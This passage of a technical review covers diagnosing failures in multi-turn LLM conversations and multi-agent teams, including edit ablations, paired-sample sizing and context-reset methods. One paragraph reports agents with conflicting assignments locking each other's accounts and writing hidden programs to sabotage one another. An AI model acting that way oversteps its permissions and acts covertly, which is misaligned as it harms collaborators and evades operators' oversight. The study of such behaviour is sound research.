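*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer team of agents that reproduced the proof without Prove2Me. The 1,000 agents, one leader and 999 helpers, used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. They took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens.

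So a specialised platform isn't necessary, at least for a newer model with a good starting point. The team started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. It also didn't depend on an agent to notice a bad proof, because a program checked every one, and few jobs offer such a reliable check.

Some failures in earlier runs came from limited computing resources rather than from how the agents communicated. When about 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Anyone investigating a stalled team should therefore check the machines before the agents' messages.

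### Teams whose members depend on each other

Large teams can work well when their members don't need each other's results. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that shared a forum while searching software for security flaws. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as many tokens. Half of the flaws the team found were outside the folders that the separate agents had been told to search. Within those folders, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

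Building a computer game together was harder. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours, and each agent submitted changes to the shared program. Larger teams got a smaller share of their changes accepted, and this share fell most steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models submitted 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them. Many conflicted with other changes, and the agents then abandoned them. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive in the prompt made little difference.

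Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high success rate with substantial work on shared files. All the games were poor, including Sonnet 5's. A high rate of accepted changes can hide a team's failure to do what it was set up to do, as the completed hotel bookings did.

Part of the cause is technical, since the number of pairs of agents whose changes might conflict rises from 45 with ten agents to 3,160 with 80. This doesn't explain why some models resolved conflicts and others abandoned their work, and the reason for that difference remains undetermined.

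#### Facts that stay with one agent

A handover can also fail because an agent never passes on its information, or because no agent acts on it. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts given to all four agents favoured the wrong option. Each agent also had facts that the others lacked, and these facts combined favoured the right option.

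Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the agents could judge the evidence, and the groups did worse because it was divided among them.

It is unclear whether that loss is technical or social. If an agent never mentioned its decisive fact, the others lacked information. If it did mention the fact and the others still kept to the option most of them already favoured, they may have been conforming. Reading the messages would show which happened in each group. The agents could then vote again with the missing facts added to everyone's context.

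#### The same choice without any contact

Agents running the same model often make the same choice even when none has seen what the others did. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them named their copy of the program "mvp-game-loop". The names matched because the agents had the same model and nearly the same context, not because of herding, since there were no earlier choices to follow.

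Such choices can overload a shared resource. When agents had to submit jobs to a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

#### Assignments that conflict

Anthropic also told three agents to translate the same program into three different programming languages, without telling them about each other. Each agent kept undoing the others' work. They soon assumed the interference was deliberate, and some locked the others' accounts or wrote hidden programs to stop them.

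The conflict had a technical origin, because the instructions were incompatible and no agent knew about the other two. The escalation may have been social, since the agents treated the changes as hostile acts. A control in which a faulty automatic program made the same changes would test this. If the agents retaliated just as much, the escalation would not depend on the interference coming from another agent.

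In 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 ended the conflict in a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents recognised that they had received conflicting instructions, removed their hostile programs and asked a person to decide.

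## Finding the cause in a given case and choosing a repair

Several causes can act on one conversation, and an edit aimed at one often also weakens another cause. Running the tests together on the same tasks shows how much of the loss each edit recovers, and how much of that a different edit would also have recovered.

### One procedure

These steps work for a single failed conversation or for a whole set of test tasks.

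1. Read the request that the software sent to the model. If it lacks a requirement, restore the requirement and run the conversation again before testing anything else.
2. Rerun the conversation several times without edits. Compare all later results with these reruns, not with the original failure.
3. Give the model the whole task in one message, first as a complete instruction and then as a list of the user's messages. If the list does as badly as the conversation, editing the history will probably not help.
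4. Rerun the conversation with the model's earlier replies neutralized, then with every requirement restated in the last message, then with both changes.
5. If the user objected to an answer, replace the objections with neutral requests to answer again.

Suppose a company runs this procedure on an assistant that writes database queries. The requests are intact and the users never object, so only the middle steps matter. All the scores in this table are invented.

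| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Complete instruction (FULL) | 90% |
| List of the pieces in one message (CONCAT) | 86% |
| Conversation, rerun without edits (SHARDED) | 60% |
| Conversation with replies neutralized | 70% |
| Conversation with requirements restated | 78% |
| Conversation with both changes | 82% |

Rewording the task lowers the score by 4 points, and spreading the task over a conversation lowers it by another 26. Neutralizing the replies recovers 10 of those 26 points, and restating the requirements recovers 18. Doing both recovers 22, so the separate gains overlap by 6 points.

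The simplest pattern that fits these figures is that, of every 100 tasks, 4 recover only when the old replies are deleted, 12 only when the requirements are restated, and 6 with either change. A task in the last group might contain an old reply with an outdated price. Deleting the reply removes the wrong price, and restating the requirements puts the right one at the end, so either edit works. Real results are less tidy because each edit also makes some tasks fail that would have succeeded, and the scores show only the net change.

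The credit for each edit therefore depends on which is made first. Neutralizing adds 10 points on its own but only 4 after restating (78% to 82%). Restating adds 18 points on its own and 12 after neutralizing (70% to 82%). Averaging over both orders gives neutralizing 7 points and restating 15, which add up to the joint gain of 22. This average, called the Shapley value in game theory, splits the overlap equally. The equal split is a convention and doesn't show which cause did more in the six shared tasks.

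The separate figures are more useful than the averages for choosing a repair. A company that already restates the requirements would gain only 4 points by also removing the replies, and might lose drafts its users want to refer to.

The combined repair still leaves the conversation 4 points below CONCAT. The remaining loss may come from the filler itself, from length, or from having the task in separate messages, or it may be chance.

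Two edits together can also recover more than the sum of their separate gains. For example, if a model follows its old answer whenever that answer is in the context, restating the requirements may help little until the old answer is removed.

Li and colleagues improved 151 conversations by replacing a single reply in each. In 100 of them, there was more than one reply whose replacement led to an improvement. Even if some of these improvements were due to chance, many conversations probably have no single reply that caused the failure.

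### Separating the source from the content between agents

For agents, the no-peer control shows whether the other agents' messages have any effect. A two-by-two design then separates the effect of the messages' content from that of their apparent author. Each agent answers a question, receives a block of text, and answers again. The letters stand for the share of correct answers that the agent changes to wrong ones.

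| Text | Notes with no author | Presented as peers' views |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a wrong answer to the question | A | B |
| Unrelated, of the same length | C | D |

A − C is the technical contrast, because the text is unsigned in both conditions and differs only in relevance. B − A, the social contrast, keeps the words the same and changes only how they are presented. Comparing D with C shows whether names change the results even when attached to irrelevant text. Subtracting D − C from B − A removes the effect of the names themselves and leaves the effect of presenting an answer as a peer's view.

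Hu and Qu tested three of the four cells, using neutral reminders as the unrelated text. In their small models, the error rate was 66.5% with unsigned statements (A), 57.4% with statements signed by numbered "persons" (B) and 19.7% with unsigned reminders (C). The technical contrast (A − C) is 46.8 points and the social contrast (B − A) is −9.1, so the signed statements did slightly less harm than the unsigned ones. They did not test signed reminders (D). If those also scored about 9 points below unsigned reminders, the names would be lowering the error rate whatever the text contained.

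Relevant text may cause the harm only if it also offers an answer that the model can choose. When the inserted statements named an answer option that did not exist, the models lost only 15.2% of their correct answers.

Gong and colleagues compared an upstream agent's message with a version that kept its evidence and layout but reversed its conclusion, which is a closer comparison than unrelated text. In all 11 combinations of model and test, the receiver's accuracy fell when a right conclusion was changed to a wrong one and rose when a wrong one was changed to a right one. This shows that the conclusion itself affects the receiver's accuracy, not just the presence of a relevant message.

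Attribution can matter more than content in other tasks. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) studied models that rate answers. Presenting material as the words of named people lowered the models' ratings by 0.07 to 0.15 points, while repeating the same material without names had little effect. The names also changed the apparent number of speakers, so the experiment does not show which feature of the attribution lowered the ratings.

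Even when a model clearly responds differently depending on who a text is attributed to, the reason remains uncertain, because the attribution can also indicate how reliable the text is. Batra and colleagues found that a peer's stated track record influenced three models more than its professional status did. In Hu and Qu's experiment, presenting the wrong answer as a retrieved reference did about as much harm (80.4%) as attributing it to a panel of experts (79.4%). A company that blames deference to experts should therefore also test attributing the text to a source that is not a person.

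### Tasks, runs and chance

All these comparisons should be paired, meaning that the same tasks appear in every condition. Tasks that succeed or fail in both conditions then cancel out, and only those whose outcome changes count. The number of tasks needed depends on how many change and on the size of the net difference:

tasks needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (c − d²) / d²

Here c is the share of tasks whose outcome changes and d is the difference in accuracy. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of size d.

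If an edit rescues 12.5% of tasks and spoils 7.5%, then c is 0.20 and d is 0.05. The formula gives about 620 tasks, or 628 without the small d² term, so about 625 is a sensible target. If the same share of tasks changes, a 10-point difference needs about 150 tasks and a 4-point difference about 970. The 4 unexplained points in the invented case could easily be chance in a test of 300 tasks. The 6-point overlap is harder to establish than an ordinary 6-point difference because it combines four uncertain scores.

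Pairing greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, across 40 comparisons from a public ranking of models, the usual formula for unpaired samples required a median of 2.15 times as many tasks as this one. More tasks are needed when they are related, since a model may fail fifty questions about one database for the same reason. On another ranking, the test was too small to separate four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models, and that number rose to six after allowing for similarity between tasks in the same subject.

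Repeated runs are necessary even at temperature zero. *Escalate on Failure* (Hudes, 2026) ran the same system twice on 225 programming exercises. The system solved 216 the first time and 215 the second, but the outcome changed on nine exercises. Running each task several times and averaging its results reduces this noise. Ten runs of one task still count as one task, because they don't show how the edit works on other tasks.

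The tasks must also include conversations that succeeded, because regression to the mean inflates any gain measured only on failures.

Someone with a single conversation can only estimate how often that one task succeeds. Detecting a rise from 60% to 78% would take about 100 runs of each version, which few people will attempt. A change from 20% to 80% should show up in about a dozen. So the procedure can identify a dominant cause from a single conversation, but not how much each of several small causes contributed to a loss.

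### Restating the task

Repeating what the user has said is the most direct repair for scattered or overlooked requirements. Laban and colleagues tested two versions of this on four kinds of task. In SNOWBALL, each user message repeats all the earlier requirements before adding a new one. In RECAP, the conversation runs normally, and one extra message at the end lists all the requirements.

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
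|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

RECAP recovered 44% of the gap between SHARDED and FULL for GPT-4o mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Laban and colleagues report that SNOWBALL recovered 15 to 20%, which matches their scores for GPT-4o (18%) but not for GPT-4o mini (31%).

RECAP's last message calls the earlier answers wrong as well as restating the list, so its larger gain can't be attributed to restating alone. A control could send the same correction without the list. SNOWBALL is a cleaner test of restating because it doesn't include the correction, and most of the loss remains. Both methods keep the model's old replies in the context, which may be why neither performs as well as CONCAT.

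Each has a practical drawback too. RECAP requires someone to know that the user has finished. SNOWBALL repeats so much that a task in eight pieces takes 36 statements instead of eight. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *MT-OSC* that SNOWBALL also often fails when a conversation moves between separate requests, because the model keeps answering the old ones.

A warning in the system prompt takes far fewer resources, but it raised GPT-4o's score by only about one point, perhaps because it didn't stop the model from answering early.

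### Starting a new conversation

Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when one goes badly, preferably with all the requirements in one message. This removes the old replies, the user's objections and any outdated requirements at once, so it is a good repair when the cause is unknown. Because it removes them all together, it reveals little about which one caused the problem.

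They suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said and pasting the result into the new conversation. This is risky because the model can still see its old mistakes when it writes the summary. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) measured this with a second model that wrote a description of the task to help the first. When the second model read only the user's messages, the first solved 80% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 60% without help. When the second model could also read the assistant's replies, the figure fell to 40%. Telling the second model to ignore the replies did not close the gap. These are single runs on small sets, but programming and database tasks showed the same drop. Users are safer copying their own messages and adding only the replies they still want to use.

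Hudes directly compares keeping a conversation with resetting it. A Qwen model running locally made four quick attempts at each exercise, seeing the test errors after each failure. If all four failed, it switched to a slower reasoning mode for up to four more attempts, either in the same conversation or in a new one with a short note about the earlier failures.

The system solved 216, 215 and 217 of the 225 exercises when it kept the conversation, and 222 and 219 when it started a new one. Starting a new one raised the average by 4.5 exercises, or 2 percentage points. If resetting made no difference, the two reset runs would still be the best two of the five about one time in ten. When the switch came after two quick attempts instead of four, the results overlapped, with 220 and 216 in the same conversation and 222 and 219 in a new one. Resetting probably helps a little, but the size of the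 benefit is uncertain.

The switch to reasoning mattered more, since ten quick attempts without it solved only 205 exercises. The model had each exercise in full from the start, so the new conversation can't have helped by collecting scattered requirements. It more likely helped because the model no longer saw its failed programs, though being shorter may also have helped.

### Condensing the history

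MT-OSC shortens a conversation while it continues. After every four turns, a second model rewrites those turns as one brief exchange, following examples of what to keep word for word and what to drop. MT-OSC uses a simple rule to leave the history unchanged when the turns contain so much recurring detail that shortening them would be risky.

With Llama 3.3 70B, the history in mathematics conversations shrank from 1,260 tokens to 354. Scores rose by 1.4 to 5.7 points on the four sharded tasks with right-or-wrong answers, but fell on a few other tests, including one that required recalling earlier turns. Across all datasets, the reduction in tokens was statistically significant, but the change in performance was not (p = 0.118). Singh and colleagues report higher average scores for all 13 models they tested on conversations of six or more turns. An ordinary summary did worse than their method,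 often because it left out the user's instructions.

The gain on database queries is hard to attribute to condensing. Scores rose from 77.0% to 79.4%, but the average history shrank by only one token, from 105 to 104, because most of those conversations were too short for the method to act on.

*Agentic Context Management* repeated the database test with its own version of MT-OSC and a different model. The score rose from 56.1% to 60.7%, but the method changed the history in only 6 of the 107 conversations. Nearly all of the improvement came from conversations it had not changed, so chance is the best explanation. When the researchers made the method act after every two turns, the score fell to 47.7%. They make no claim about long conversations, which Singh and colleagues designed the method for.

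### A second model that manages the context

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* proposes a system called AC3 that does more than summarize. A second model writes a description of the task from the user's messages alone, as the mediator in earlier work did, and then compares the assistant's replies with it. If this model finds a problem, the version called Reset discards the conversation and gives the assistant the description, a note of what was right so far, and the latest message.

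The table shows the results on all 107 database tasks, without any selection of failures.

| What the assistant received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | 56.1% |
| Faithful summary, updated every turn | 53.3% |
| User's messages joined into one | 63.6% |
| Conversation without the assistant's replies | 69.2% |
| Rebuilt task description (Reset) | 75.7% |

The summary failed despite using extra computation, so computation alone does not explain Reset's gain of 19.6 points. The model that wrote the summaries was instructed to preserve the content, and a faithful summary keeps any mistakes in the conversation. None of the 340 summaries pointed out an error by the assistant.

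The apparent benefit of Reset depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On programming tasks that researchers chose because models often failed them, Reset raised the score from 15.8% to 57.9%. On a full set of 100 tasks, it raised the score from 83.0% to 92.0%. The assistant and procedure may also have differed between the two tests, but the smaller gain is much closer to what an ordinary user could expect.

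The benefit disappears when the assistant's turns contain information that exists nowhere else. In a simulated support service for a telephone company, agents look up a customer's settings with tools, and the results appear only in the assistant's turns. Three models completed 68 to 79% of the tasks with the full conversation. Without the assistant's turns, they completed none because they kept repeating the same lookups. A cautious version of Reset completed 58 to 72%, and no version of AC3 beat the full conversation. A repair that removes replies should therefore keep tool results and any draft the user may mention again.

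### Removing or correcting another agent's message

The same trade-off applies between agents. Gong and colleagues found that removing the upstream agent's message raised the receiver's accuracy by 10.9 points on database questions where the upstream agent was wrong. Where the upstream agent was right, removal lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 points, depending on the test. To avoid lowering accuracy overall, software that removes suspect messages would need about 66% of its removals to be correct on the database questions, and about 94% on one test of linked facts.

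Correcting the message can work better than a general warning. The receiver improved most when it was told exactly where the error was, less when it was warned to be careful, and not at all when it was pointed to the wrong place. The experiment relied on knowing the right answers, so its results are an upper limit for a system that has to find the errors itself.

### Why a successful repair does not prove its cause

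A repair can work for a reason unrelated to the fault it was meant to fix. Restating a task helps with lost requirements, but it also helps when nothing has been lost. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) put each prompt twice in one message, with the models' reasoning turned off. Accuracy improved in 47 of 70 tests and clearly fell in none. The suggested reason is that a model reads from left to right, so the early words of a prompt can draw on the later ones only in the second copy.

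One way to check for this is to apply the repair where the suspected cause is absent. In the invented case, the company could repeat the list of requirements in the CONCAT message. If that raised the score from 86% to 90%, up to 4 of the 18 points gained by restating might be unrelated to the conversation.

AC3 gives two more examples. In mathematics, 47% of the second model's notes already contained the answer, so the assistant only had to copy it. On the remaining problems, the notes did not improve the score (−2.6 points, well within chance). The notes for database and programming tasks almost never contained the answer, and the gains on those tasks remained. But on the 107 database tasks, the rebuilt description scored 12 points higher than the user's own messages joined into one. Undoing the damage of the conversation should only raise the score to the level of the joined messages, so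 the second model was probably also doing part of the assistant's work.

The researchers designed AC3 to find and remove harmful passages. To test whether it did, they took 111 passages from assistants' replies and reran the final turn with and without each one. A minority of the passages changed accuracy substantially, but the average effect was close to zero. In the part of the sample they could check, Reset discarded 61 of 66 passages, and those it discarded were no more harmful than those it kept. It removed the harmful passages because it removed nearly everything, and the improvement came from rebuilding the task.
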